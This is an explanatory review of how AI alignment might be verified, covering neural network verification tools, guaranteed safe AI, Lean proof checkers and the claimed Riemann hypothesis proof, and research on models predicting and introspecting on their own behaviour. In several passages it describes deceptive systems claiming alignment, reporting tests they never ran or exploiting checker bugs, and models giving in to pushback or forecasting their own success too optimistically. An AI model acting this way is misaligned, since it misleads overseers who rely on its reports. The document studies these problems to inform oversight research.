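The leading tools avoid checking every combination when they can. They first calculate rough bounds on each unit's output, then split the problem into cases only where those bounds are too loose.

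Suppose two units both compute ReLU(*x*), where *x* lies between −1 and 1, and the network outputs the difference between them. The output is always 0, but bounding each unit separately gives a range of 0 to 1 for each, which would allow a difference of anything from −1 to 1. If the tool handles positive and negative values of *x* separately, the network is linear in each case and the difference is exactly 0. The tool keeps splitting cases until it finds a proof or a counterexample, or runs out of time.

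In the 2026 competition, 13 tools attempted 3,373 problems in the main track. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them, proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. Vibecheck, which its developers produced over two months with the coding agent Claude Code, came second with 3,108. The problems included these:

| Network | Number of weights | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|
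| Detector of questions such as "are you a robot?" | about 4,000 | Every point in a region around a sentence's numerical representation gets the same label |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | about 13,000 | For given ranges of five measurements, the advice to the pilot meets a stated condition |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Changing each pixel value by up to 1/255 of its range does not change the label |
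| The image classifier VGGNet-16 | 138 million | Small changes to some or all of 150,528 pixel values do not change the label |

A language model with eight billion weights is nearly 60 times as large as the biggest of these. The vision transformers are closest to language models in design, but they have only two or three layers, and their designers simplified them to make verification easier.

Most of the properties also concern only a small region around one known input, such as a particular photograph. One group of problems covers every state of a control system within stated bounds, but its networks have at most six inputs.

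Special training can make a network easier to verify, but verification still takes a lot of computing time. On six image classifiers trained this way, the verifier α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000 cases, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per case. One classifier labelled 83.5% of ordinary test images correctly, but α,β-CROWN could prove that the label would stay correct under small pixel changes for only 66.0%.

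The tools also make mistakes. In the main track, eight of the 13 gave at least one incorrect result or failed to supply a valid counterexample. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. But when a tool reports that a property holds, users have to trust the tool unless it also writes out a proof. Ladner and colleagues name such proofs as a long-term goal for the competition.

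### The gap between the specification and the goal

Even if these tools could handle the largest language models, a proof would cover only the property that somebody wrote down. People can write down the wrong property in mathematics too. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post about the proof-checking language Lean, gives a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a<sup>n</sup>* + *b<sup>n</sup>* = *c<sup>n</sup>* when *n* is at least 3. The faulty version looks right but is false because it allows zeros, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

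Somebody would notice this error when they failed to prove the statement. An error that made the statement too easy to prove might go unnoticed, because the proof would succeed. A proof may also establish less than readers assume. Of 290 mathematical results that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not said that it did.

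Alignment has no agreed formal statement. The rule "Never delete files outside the project folder" is precise, but an agent could obey it and still email the files to a stranger. Banning that too would leave other kinds of harm possible. "Act in the user's interests" covers far more, but nobody has turned it into a condition that a computer can check.

A proof about an AI system's effects also needs a description of its surroundings. One group of problems in the verification competition concerns a network that uses camera images to steer an aircraft along a taxiway. Nobody can list all the pictures the camera might take, so the researchers added a second network that generates a picture from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that represent other variation. The combined system has only these four inputs, which makes verification feasible. But any guarantee covers only pictures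 that the second network can generate, so it excludes snowy taxiways if the network never produces one.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes that developers make these assumptions explicit. Under this proposal, a guaranteed safe system comes with a *world model*, which describes how the system affects its surroundings, and a *safety specification*, which states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* then establishes that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The verifier may provide a proof or an upper limit on the probability of a violation.

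For a lift, the world model would describe the motor, cable and doors, and the specification might be that the doors never open between floors. The world model should include every possible effect that matters to the specification, but it need not describe the whole world. Where details are uncertain, the proposal recommends allowing for too many possibilities rather than too few, if feasible.

The undecidability theorems do not rule this out, since developers can look for a system on which the verifier succeeds. The proposal also meets Majumdar's requirement that any alignment guarantee state the range of situations it covers. Gumbau Mezquita is more critical of such methods, arguing that every practical safeguard sacrifices unrestricted self-modification, fast verification or an exact guarantee. However, a lift controller does not need unrestricted self-modification.

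A general assistant is harder to prove aligned, because it affects the world mainly through what it tells people. Its world model would have to cover how people respond to advice, including people who misunderstand it or want to misuse it. A model that allowed for any response would be conservative enough, but almost any useful answer could then lead to harm, so no useful assistant would pass verification.

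The guarantee also depends on the accuracy of the world model. Suppose the verifier proves that the chance of serious harm is below one in a million if the model is right, but there is a 1% chance that the model omits something important. The real risk could then be about 1%, ten thousand times the figure in the guarantee. The approach therefore seems most promising where the AI's surroundings are simple, or where the AI produces something people can check before using it, such as a computer program.

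### What a system's own word is worth

A developer could also ask an AI system whether it is aligned. Suppose that an aligned system would say yes 99% of the time, and that a misaligned one would say yes 97% of the time, because it wants people to keep using it or because training has taught it to give that answer. If the developer initially put the chance that the system was aligned at 50%, a yes should raise this to only about 50.5%. A no would be stronger evidence. A misaligned system is three times as likely to give that answer, so it should lower the figure to 25%.

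An AI system's claim to be aligned is weak evidence because a misaligned system may make the same claim, not because of incompleteness. Similarly, a bank learns little from asking loan applicants whether they are honest, even though no theorem prevents them from knowing. If misaligned systems usually admitted to being misaligned, a claim of alignment would be good evidence, even though Gödel's theorem would still hold.

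The system might instead run a test on itself and report the result. *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* (2016) points out that a verifier that checks itself may contain an error that makes it wrongly report that it is correct. A deceptive system could also report a test that it never ran. Either way, the developer has to trust the system before relying on its report.

A proof can remove the need for trust. If someone says that 8,051 is not a prime number, we may or may not believe them. If they add that it is 83 × 97, we can multiply, and their honesty no longer matters. An outside checker also does not need to understand how they found the factors. (Wolpert's theorems likewise allow an outside device to have a guarantee about a system that the system cannot have about itself.)

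### Models that prove their answers

Computer scientists study this arrangement as an *interactive proof*, in which a *prover* tries to convince a *verifier* that a claim is true. For the simplest case, *iSMC* (2026) defines a proof system as *sound* if no prover, even a dishonest one, can make the verifier accept a false claim. When the verifier makes random choices, soundness usually allows a small chance of error.

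*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes Amit and colleagues' work on *self-proving models*. They train a model to give an answer and then convince a fixed, hand-written verifier that the answer is correct. Soundness holds against every prover, so it does not depend on training, although how often the model convinces the verifier does.

Take the claim that the greatest common divisor of 1,071 and 462 is 21. A model could support it with these three equations:

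- 1,071 = 51 × 21
- 462 = 22 × 21
- 21 = 7 × 462 − 3 × 1,071

The first two show that 21 divides both numbers. The third shows that any number that divides both also divides 21, so no common divisor is larger. A verifier can check all three with simple arithmetic, even if the model found them by guessing or is trying to deceive the user.

The guarantee covers one answer at a time. The model may fail to prove its next answer, or it may give a correct proof and later do something harmful, so a proof doesn't certify that the model is aligned. As *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) notes, the method also relies on hand-designed proof systems, which limits it to questions for which somebody has built a verifier.

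Another language model could serve as the verifier for a wider range of questions, but without the guarantee. *Trust but Verify* (2026) found that such a verifier can accept flawed arguments or reject good ones on subjects near the limit of its abilities. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, its verdicts were little better than chance.

### Who checks the checker

In mathematics, a single verifier can check a wide range of claims. The proof checker Lean has a small central program, the *kernel*, that checks every step of a proof, so users have to trust the kernel but not whoever wrote the proof. In 2026 AI systems became good at finding bugs in proof checkers, including Lean's kernel. Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that some people worried an AI agent might exploit such a bug to get a false proof accepted. He had not seen an agent try this unless asked to.

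The response included a new checker called con-leche. Anthropic's Claude models wrote it under Breitner's close supervision, and they also wrote a proof that it is consistent. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that the proof shows that whatever con-leche accepts holds in a mathematical model built from set theory. The proof assumes that set theory is consistent, so it does not conflict with Gödel's theorem.

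An AI system thus wrote a checker and certified its own work. The certificate is credible evidence because Lean's official kernel, which Claude did not write, checked the proof. A bug in that kernel could still have let a faulty proof through, and a bug in the compiler, which translates con-leche into machine code, could make the running program differ from the one in the proof. To reduce the second risk, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into the programming language Rust, and a verification tool to prove that the translation follows the same checking algorithm. As de Moura argues, the same bug is very unlikely to affect both languages' compilers.

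### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

These checkers soon had an important test. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis is a famous conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that there was no paper, only a four-page note and Lean code. The code was 17 million lines long. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the proof was correct.

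They confirmed four things:

1. The formal statement of the hypothesis is right. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and experts had examined it carefully.
2. The code compiles without errors, as dozens of people found on their own machines.
3. The theorem that the code proves is exactly the one in Mathlib. Two independent tools compared them.
4. Every step is valid, according to several checkers written by different people in different programming languages.

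*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) describes many of these checks in detail. The proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. An independent checker called nanoda accepted it in 28 minutes, and con-leche accepted it in just over three.

Claude was involved in almost every stage. It helped find the proof and wrote con-leche, and Sutherland used Claude Code to run his checks. This would be a serious weakness if the case for the proof depended on trusting Claude. But Claude did not write nanoda or the official kernel, and anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the checks, so nobody had to read 17 million lines or judge Claude's honesty.

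People did have to agree on the statement, but it is only two lines of Lean that rely on Mathlib's definitions. Other theorems are much harder to state. In October the company Axiom Math announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups. Its formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and according to the Xena post, its author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. A formal statement of alignment would probably be longer still, and experts would have no accepted informal version to compare it with.

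An AI system could nevertheless give a proof that it has some narrower property, such as never sending a customer's data outside the company. People would have to write the statement being proved or check it closely, because a deceptive system could choose one that is true but leaves it a way around the rule. They would also need to know that the proof is about the system they are running. Sutherland faced a small version of this problem and compared more than 8,000 Mathlib files byte for byte with the official copies. A developer could do the same with a model's weights, but would also have to make sure that the software and hardware running them behave as assumed in the proof.

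## How well language models predict their own behaviour

Without a proof of how a model will behave, a developer can ask it to predict what it would do and then check the prediction. Testers usually collect the prediction and the actual answer in separate conversations. Accuracy depends heavily on what the model has to predict. Researchers disagree about whether a correct prediction shows that a model has any special knowledge of itself.

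### Separating self-knowledge from good guessing

Much of the later work builds on or criticises a test from *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024). Suppose a model would continue the words "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji". When the tester asks what the second letter of its continuation would be, the model should answer "u". If the tester asked for the continuation itself, the model could ignore the rest of the question and continue the sentence as usual. The model also has to answer immediately, because otherwise it could write "Fuji" first and read off the letter.

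A high score may be only weak evidence that a model knows its own behaviour. If a model continues number sequences with an even number 80% of the time, it can score 80% by always predicting "even". Other answers are easy for anyone to predict, such as the second digit of the model's answer to 9 × 4.

Binder and colleagues used a *cross-prediction test*. They trained two models on a record of the first model's behaviour, then asked both to predict the first model's answers to new prompts. If the first model does better, it seems to have information that the record does not contain. The gap between the two scores measures this privileged access.

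### Models trained to predict themselves

Binder and colleagues ran the test on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. Each model learned from 30,000 examples, drawn from six sets of prompts, and then made forecasts about six other sets. Before this training, GPT-4o was right 32.6% of the time, roughly what it would have scored by always giving the most common answer. Afterwards, the two main models scored as follows:

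| Model whose answers are the target | Its own forecasts | The other model's forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% |

GPT-4o and Llama each predicted their own behaviour better than the other model did, so a difference in general forecasting ability cannot fully explain the gap. GPT-4o's predictions of Llama stopped improving after about 10,000 examples, so extra data did not close the gap. GPT-3.5's advantage in predicting itself was only 0.8 percentage points.

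In a further experiment, Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without any further training in self-prediction. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. A model that had only memorised facts about itself would have kept predicting the old behaviour.

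The advantage disappeared on some tasks, such as predicting whether the model would change its answer when a user asked "Are you sure?" Llama was right about itself 74.5% of the time, while GPT-4o was right about Llama 76.5% of the time. When the real response was long, the models also did no better than always guessing the most common answer, such as when they predicted the main character's name in a story they would write. The training did not clearly improve performance on most other tests of self-knowledge, such as coordinating with a copy of oneself.

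Binder and colleagues suggest that a model may predict its own behaviour by *self-simulation*, working out its answer internally and then identifying the second letter. This would explain the failures on stories and reviews, because a model can hardly compose a whole story before it writes its first word.

### Comparing a model with its near twins

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) point out in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* that a second model may be worse at predicting the first model's behaviour because the two are very different, not because the first has any access to itself. They therefore included nearly identical models, some of which differ only in the random seed used in training.

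The researchers tested 21 open models, with 1.5 billion to 405 billion weights and no special training in self-prediction. They gave each model pairs of sentences like "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps", and calculated the probability it assigned to each sentence to see which it was more likely to write. Separately, they asked it which sentence was better English. If a model has access to its own probabilities, its answers should match those probabilities better than they match the probabilities of a very similar model.

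The analysis found no such advantage in the 294 pairs on which the models disagreed enough for a difference to show. The correlation between stated preferences and probabilities never exceeded 0.25 (1 would be a perfect match), even when both came from the same model. A second experiment, on choosing the next word in a text, gave the same result. It included random strings of words, where no choice is correct and a model's own leanings should matter most.

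This test is demanding because a model with perfect access to its own probabilities would also predict its twin's well, so it would gain little extra when the target was itself. But such a model would have produced correlations far above 0.25. The result is therefore evidence against access to these probabilities in models without special training, though it doesn't contradict what Binder and colleagues found after training.

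### Guessing one's own temperature

A similar dispute concerns whether models introspect when they infer their sampling temperature from a sentence they have just written. Comsa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, count a correct inference as a modest form of introspection. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, disagree, comparing it to a patient learning from a thermometer that he has a fever.

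Researchers asked four GPT and Gemini models to write a factual, ordinary or "crazy" sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game), at 21 sampling temperatures from 0 to 2. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting. In a second experiment, which used only clearly low and clearly high temperatures, their accuracy was no better than chance. They were no better at judging their own temperature than other models were at judging it.

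Song, Lederman and colleagues also propose a stricter standard for privileged access, which requires a model to learn about its internal states more reliably than an outsider could with no more computation. Self-simulation would probably fail this standard, since an outsider could run the model on the prompt and look at the second letter of the answer.

### Tasks with no correct answer

*Me, Myself, and π* reports a more positive result for leading models without special training. Its 796 test items have no standard answer that every model would give. The models had to do four things:

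- forecast which word they would write at a given position, from first to tenth
- forecast, without reasoning, which side of an ethical dilemma they would choose after reasoning at length
- identify which of five similar questions had led to one of their answers
- write clues from which a fresh copy of the model could guess a secret word

On average, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them. A gap this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time if there were no real advantage. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because each model was compared with quite different models rather than near twins. We also learn little from the clue task, since every model scored above 90%.

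GPT-5.2's forecast of the choice it would make after reasoning about a dilemma was closer to that choice than its immediate answer was. The model may be able to predict where its reasoning will lead, but it is also plausible that asking for a forecast just makes it analyse the dilemma more carefully. When the researchers examined a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, they found that asking for a forecast made it spread its attention over more of the text, which they suspect leads to a more careful analysis.

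Another experiment suggests how self-prediction could arise without anyone training for it. Researchers trained Qwen3-8B to respond to 500 questions with randomly chosen first or second words. The model got better at answering "What will my first word likely be?", although its training had included no such questions.

### Forecasts of harmful behaviour

Developers want to know whether a model would lie under pressure or misuse a tool. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested how well models predict such behaviour in themselves, using nine sets of behavioural tests. The nine models included Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and they ran these three both with and without reasoning.

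One set measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when a user pushes back, in each of many school and university subjects. The model has to forecast its rate for each subject, and its score is the correlation between the forecasts and the measured rates. Blandfort and Pawar also made forecasts in ways that involved no self-knowledge. The average correlations were:

| Source of the forecast | Correlation with the model's behaviour |
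|---|---|
| The model, about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, about itself, with its measured rates in other situations | 0.19 |
| A different model, with the same measured rates | 0.28 |
| The model, about itself, with the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, about "capable AI agents in general", with the exact test questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' average forecast about themselves, with the exact test questions | 0.35 |
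| Other models' average measured behaviour | 0.53 |

Information improved the forecasts, but asking the model about itself did not. The models seem to predict their own behaviour from a rough theory of how AI assistants behave. Frontier models had a better theory but were no better at identifying their own tendencies.

Blandfort and Pawar estimate that, on tests of whether agents follow a company's policies, up to about 97% of the reliable variation is specific to the model. The models therefore differed in ways that their self-reports could have captured but did not.

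Asking about "you" rather than AI agents in general did have one consistent effect, which was to lower the models' forecast rates of harmful behaviour by about 15 percentage points. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, wrongly forecast that it would never give in to pushback on any subject.

### Forecasts of whether an answer will be right

A model may also contain information about itself that doesn't appear in its output. To look for such information, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, trained a *probe*, a simple statistical classifier, to predict whether a model's answer would be correct, based on the model's internal activity as it processed the question. They trained a second probe to predict the same model's success from a different model's activity on the same question.

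The models were Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. Across all questions, the second probe usually did about as well as the first. But the models were right or wrong together on roughly 80% of factual questions, so signs that one would fail often applied to the other too. When Ashuach and colleagues looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, the probe using the model's own activity did about 5% better on factual questions but no better in mathematics.

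They suggest that the advantage comes from memory. Whether a model can recall a singer's birthplace depends on what that model has stored, while a hard equation is hard for all models. The 5% may overstate how useful the information is, because these are the questions on which the other model's chances of success are misleading. The experiment shows only that researchers can extract the information, and a model may be unable to use it in a forecast.

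### Agents that forecast their own success

Forecasts of success matter most for long tasks, where failure wastes time or causes damage. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), Barkan, Black and Sourbut asked models to estimate their chances of success on 1,140 short programming tasks before attempting them. All the models were overconfident, though most could tell easier tasks from harder ones better than chance.

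Barkan and colleagues then offered the models a series of nine contracts. A model gained $1 if it accepted a contract and completed the task, and lost $1 if it accepted and failed. It could complete about half of the tasks, so accepting every contract earned nothing on average. Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned from its failures to accept only about half the contracts, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many as before and made almost no profit. The models' decisions were reasonable given their forecasts, so the poor results came mainly from forecasts that were too high.

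Overconfidence was just as marked on harder work. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, gave coding agents 100 tasks that typically required changes to several files. A second agent, built on the same model, inspected the finished work and estimated the chance that it was correct:

| Model | Average estimate | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|
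| GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |

For all three models, estimates made before the task began were slightly better at separating successes from failures than estimates made after seeing the work, although the differences were small enough to be due to chance. Plausible-looking solutions may have reassured the models. In one case, a model's estimated chance of success rose from 45% before the work to 82% after it, even though the solution was wrong.

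Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained an agent to predict its own success more accurately. The agent, based on the small model Qwen2.5-7B, stated its confidence at every step of a simulated household task, and training rewarded it when its confidence matched the final outcome. The average gap between its stated confidence and its actual success rate fell from 42 percentage points to below 12.

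The agent mainly learned which tasks it would fail. It was much less able to tell which of several attempts at the same task would succeed. Its predictions are therefore useful for deciding which tasks to give it, but less useful for deciding whether to interrupt it halfway through.

### How far an observer can get by watching

An observer who only watches an agent also faces limits. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, prove how much such an observer can infer about an agent's choices in a new situation, even with unlimited records of its past behaviour. They assume that the agent always chooses what is best according to its world model (its internal picture of causes and effects), and that this model is right about the effects of the agent's actions in the situations it trained in.

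Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. Suppose there are five equally common types of patient, two of which have healthy blood pressure. Treatment A helps one of those two types and one of the other three. Treatment B helps both types with healthy blood pressure and one of the other three. Every patient then starts taking a second drug that makes their blood pressure healthy. The question is which treatment the AI will choose.

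The records don't show how the last three types would respond to either treatment once their blood pressure had changed. Treatment A might now help one to four of the five types, and B two to five. If the AI's world model implies that A helps one type and B helps four, it will choose B. If it implies that A helps four and B helps two, it will choose A. Both world models fit everything the observer has seen.

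Bellot and colleagues give an exact condition for when the observer can rule out a choice. In this example, B's success rate must exceed A's by at least

> P(healthy blood pressure and success with B) + P(healthy blood pressure and failure with A) − 1

where the probabilities come from the old records. This is 0.4 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.4, so B could be worse than A and the observer can't rule out either. If four-fifths of patients had naturally had healthy blood pressure, and the treatments had worked equally well for them as before, the result would be 0.8 + 0.4 − 1 = 0.2. The AI would then certainly not choose A. The more the new situation resembles common cases in the old one, the more an observer can predict.

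Knowing the AI's world model also narrows the range. Suppose the observer learns that, in the AI's model, anything that influences a patient's blood pressure can affect whether a treatment works only through blood pressure. The success rates for patients with naturally healthy blood pressure, 50% for A and 100% for B, would then apply to everyone, and the AI would choose B.

The theorem gives a reason to want self-prediction, because the agent has the world model that the observer lacks. But the experiments on current language models suggest that the agent may be unable to report what that world model implies. An observer who can run a copy of the agent in the new situation doesn't need the report.

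### Why the forecasts go wrong

The diagonal argument does not explain these failures. In most of the tests, the model did not have its forecast available during the run it was predicting. Hathidara's agent did state its confidence during the run, but it had no reason to act against its own forecasts. Wolpert's theorem about a device's current answer does not apply either. The errors also do not look like the result of a logical limit, because they occur on ordinary tasks, are mostly optimistic, and decrease with training.

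The best-supported cause of poor self-prediction is that ordinary training gives models little practice at it. When Hathidara rewarded an agent only for how it performed a shopping task, its confidence remained almost useless for telling successes from failures. When accurate confidence was rewarded too, the agent gave a successful step higher confidence than an unsuccessful one 82% to 88% of the time, depending on the form of the reward (guessing would give 50%). But Blandfort and Pawar found that training a model on its own record also changed its behaviour, so it partly described how it had behaved before the training.

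Limited computation probably matters too, but the evidence is less direct. It is consistent with the failures Binder and colleagues saw on long answers, where the model had to forecast a whole story in a single step. An agent's run may include dozens of actions, too many to simulate in a quick forecast. However, more computation did not reliably help in tests by Barkan and colleagues, where models that reasoned before answering were no better at forecasting their success on long tasks than models that did not.

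The wording of the instructions also affects the forecasts. When Kaddour and colleagues told the inspecting agents to look for bugs, the estimates fell. On one faulty solution, the estimate dropped from 85% to 25% because the agent noticed that a later step would discard the new data. The instruction seemed to help Claude and Gemini separate good work from bad. For GPT-5.2 Codex, it lowered all the estimates by about the same amount, and a simple statistical correction could have done this better.

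A model's behaviour can also depend on wording that seems irrelevant. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues report that the model Gemma 3 27B misdescribed a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts when a function in it had inputs named "max" and "min". When the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b", which didn't change what the code did, the model made the mistake in only one of 30 attempts. To predict its error, Gemma would have had to predict the effect of the names. After the researchers trained models on thousands of such experiments, the models became better at predicting which changes to a prompt would alter their behaviour, even in kinds of test that the training had left out.

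## How accurately language models report their internal states

A developer can check a model's forecast of its behaviour by waiting to see what it does. A report on an internal state is harder to check. If a model reports that a customer's name had no influence on its loan decision, the developer can't tell from the decision alone whether that is true, and needs other evidence about how the model made it.

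### Two conditions for introspection

Singh and colleagues propose two conditions for introspection in a strong sense. One is *privileged access*, which means the report must depend on internal states in a way that nobody could reproduce from the input alone. The other is *second-order computation*, which means some process in the model must represent the state as a state, for example as "my answer was a guess", and the report must come from that representation.

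A model can describe its internal state correctly without introspecting. Suppose a model reads a glowing film review and correctly reports that its internal activity leaned towards "positive". Anyone who read the review could have guessed this, and the model could have produced the report by judging the review, without representing its own activity.

The second-order condition asks for more than causal dependence on the state. Singh and colleagues imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the total size of a model's activations (the numbers that make up its internal activity) passes a threshold. The rule could be very accurate, and its output would depend on the internal state, but it would not monitor that state as such. Accuracy alone can't distinguish it from real self-monitoring. (Wolpert's devices likewise know that they know something without examining themselves.)

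Some published tests of introspection don't require privileged access to the model's internal states. Li Ji-An and colleagues showed models sentences with labels computed from the models' own activations, and the models learned to predict the labels of new sentences. Singh and colleagues found that simple classifiers did at least as well using only the representations of the words before the model had processed them. When Singh and colleagues used labels based on an arbitrary pattern in the activations, unrelated to the meaning of the sentences, the models scored little better than if they had always given the more common label.

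In another test, Noam Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues asked a model to predict how strongly its activations favoured a remembered fact, such as that Paris is the capital of France, over a false claim in the prompt, such as that Rome is. Llama 3 70B chose the right one of three possible answers 46% of the time, but a classifier that saw only the names "France" and "Rome" was right 50% of the time.

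### Concept injection

Lindsey avoided this problem by creating the internal state that the model had to report. The method, *concept injection*, works like this:

1. Record the model's activations just before it answers "Tell me about bread", and subtract its average activations for the same request about other words. The difference is a pattern that represents bread.
2. Tell the model that researchers can inject thoughts into its activations, and that they will do so on some trials.
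3. Ask whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about.
4. On injection trials, add the pattern to the activations at one layer (one of the successive stages of the model's calculation) while the model reads the question and answers.
5. Count a success only if the answer is coherent, reports an injection, names the right concept, and reports the injection before mentioning the concept.

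The order matters in the last step because a model that has already written an odd word could infer from its own text that a thought was injected. In one trial, Claude Opus 4.1 denied noticing anything, described its mental state as "my typical amphitheaters", and only then reported an injected thought about amphitheatres.

Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of injection trials at best, but it reported no injections in 100 trials without one. It did best with abstract nouns such as "justice". Lindsey also injected the patterns while asking unrelated questions to which the model normally answered no. The model did not start answering yes, so a general tendency to say yes under injection doesn't explain the result.

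Most trials failed. In one, after an injection of the concept "ocean", the model reported detecting nothing and added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The concept had affected the model's wording but had not produced a correct report. Even successful answers contained details that nobody could verify, such as a description of the thought as "overly intense".

A further experiment suggests that models can use their earlier states without being asked to introspect. Lindsey inserted the word "bread" as Opus 4.1's reply where it made no sense. On the next turn, the model called the word an accident. But when Lindsey also injected the pattern for bread into the model's activations before that reply, the model called the word intentional. It seems to have used its earlier activations to judge whether the word was intentional.

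### Replications and the mechanism behind them

Researchers have since found similar abilities in models whose weights are public. Lederman and Mahowald (2026) report in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* that these models can detect an injection even when they can't reliably identify the concept. Their wrong guesses tend to be common, concrete words such as "apple".

In *Latent Introspection* (2026), Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues injected concepts into an earlier part of a conversation with a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. By default, the model generated text denying the injection, although its middle layers contained clear signs of it that faded in the final layers. When the prompt included an argument that AI introspection is possible, the detection rate rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while the false positive rate rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

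Macar and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, traced how detection works in Gemma 3 27B by studying its *features*, recurring patterns of activity that often have a recognisable meaning. Some late features, which they call gates, promote the answer "no" by default. Hundreds of thousands of earlier features each respond to particular kinds of disturbance and together suppress the gates, allowing the model to answer "yes". When the researchers reset the most important gates to the levels they have without an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. Naming the concept relies largely on other mechanisms in later layers, which fits what Lederman and Mahowald observed.

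The ability to detect an injection comes from the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Before that training, Gemma reported an injection in 42.3% of trials without one, about as often as in trials with one. Macar and colleagues found that the crucial stage for another model, OLMo, was training on pairs of better and worse answers, and that training it to imitate good answers was not enough.

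Assistant training also seems to discourage the reports. When Macar and colleagues removed the pattern of activity that makes Gemma refuse requests, its detection rate for concepts injected at a weaker strength rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and its false positive rate rose from 0% to 7.3%. Gemma detected and correctly named the concept in only 24.1% of trials, up from 4.6%.

In a separate experiment, they trained a single pattern that, when added to the model's activations, raised detection by about 75 percentage points on new concepts with no false positives. They think it worked mainly by making the model more assertive about what it could already detect. They also describe work by Rivera and Africa, who trained a model to detect 95.5% of injections and name 71.2% of the concepts. Models can therefore do much better than Lindsey's 20%.

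### An injected thought or an odd prompt

It is less clear what the models are detecting. In Lindsey's design, an injection is the only unusual event, so "something is unusual" and "somebody altered my activations" are true in the same trials. Singh and colleagues added trials in which they wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with some concept but did not alter its activations.

Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern on the two original kinds of trial, but they often reported an injection in the new trials too. The researchers then added a third possible answer, that the text had manipulated the model. Llama did little better than chance, and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Gemma 3 27B also passed the original test and failed the extended one. Singh and colleagues could not test Claude because only Anthropic has access to its activations.

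This shows that these models' reports don't specifically track injections, but they may still track an internal state. Someone who feels dizzy can report it correctly without knowing whether medicine or heat caused it. Singh and colleagues agree that identifying the source of a state is different from having a second-order representation of it. The injection experiments show that some reports causally depend on internal states, but they don't settle whether any process in the model represents those states as its own.

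### Reporting the preferences behind a choice

Users are more likely to ask a model why it chose one option over another. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose on behalf of 100 characters, such as Macbeth shopping for a flat. For each character, they randomly set how much each of five attributes, such as ceiling height, counted for or against an option. The training examples showed the characters' choices but not these weights.

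The researchers then estimated from new choices how much importance each model really gave to each attribute. In separate conversations, they asked the model to state those numbers. Finally, they trained the models on correct statements for some characters and tested them on others. The correlations between stated and actual importance were:

| Preferences | Model | Before training on reports | After |
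|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from the examples | GPT-4o | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| Learned from the examples | GPT-4o-mini | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Already present in the model | GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.71 |
| Already present in the model | GPT-4o-mini | 0.40 | 0.70 |

The highest correlation Plunkett and colleagues know of in people is about 0.80. Versions of the models that had never seen the characters' choices could not guess the learned preferences (correlations of 0.10 and −0.01), so common sense doesn't explain the results in the first two rows.

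General knowledge might explain much of the last two results. When a model decides which cereal Jean Valjean would prefer, it may draw on what it knows about people's tastes both to choose and to describe how it chose. Even for the learned preferences, Plunkett and colleagues leave open whether the models introspected. Training a model to make certain choices may also have taught it to describe itself as making them, without needing to examine how it chooses.

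### Training models to explain their own workings

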